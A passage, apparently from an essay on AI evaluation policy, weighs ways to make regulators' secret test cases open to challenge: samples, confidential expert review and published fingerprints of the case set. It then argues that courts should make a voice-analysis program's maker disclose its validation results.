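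Publishing 100 cases therefore has few drawbacks, but it doesn't reveal much. If the doctors' answer key is wrong in 5 of the 1,000 cases, a random sample of 100 has only about a 41% chance of including any of them.

| Arrangement | What a challenger can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all the cases after each test | Every case and every grade | The regulator has to write a new test each time |
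| Publish a random sample | Faults that affect many cases | Rare faults usually stay hidden |
| Publish only the procedure for writing and grading cases | Whether the test suits the legal question | Individual mistakes stay hidden |
| Let the challenger's expert see everything in confidence | Every case and every grade | The public has to trust the expert, who might leak the cases |
| Publish a digital fingerprint of the cases before the test | Whether the cases disclosed later are the ones the tester used | It reveals nothing about their quality |

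The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the full set of cases. Nobody can reconstruct the cases from the code, but changing a single word in them produces a different code. The fingerprint would stop a regulator or developer from quietly replacing an embarrassing case after a dispute began.

These arrangements work better together. For the triage licence, the regulator could publish the procedure, the fingerprint and a small sample of the cases, let an expert acting for any serious challenger inspect the rest in confidence, and release all the cases when it retires them. The expert should not work for a competing developer, which may be hard to arrange in a small field.

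A court has much less reason to allow secrecy. The version of the voice program that produced the evidence is already fixed, so showing the defence the validation recordings cannot improve that version's score. The maker might train a later version on them, and the speakers may not want strangers to hear their voices, but a protective order can deal with both. If the maker still refuses to show how the program scored on each recording, the judge has a good reason to exclude the result.
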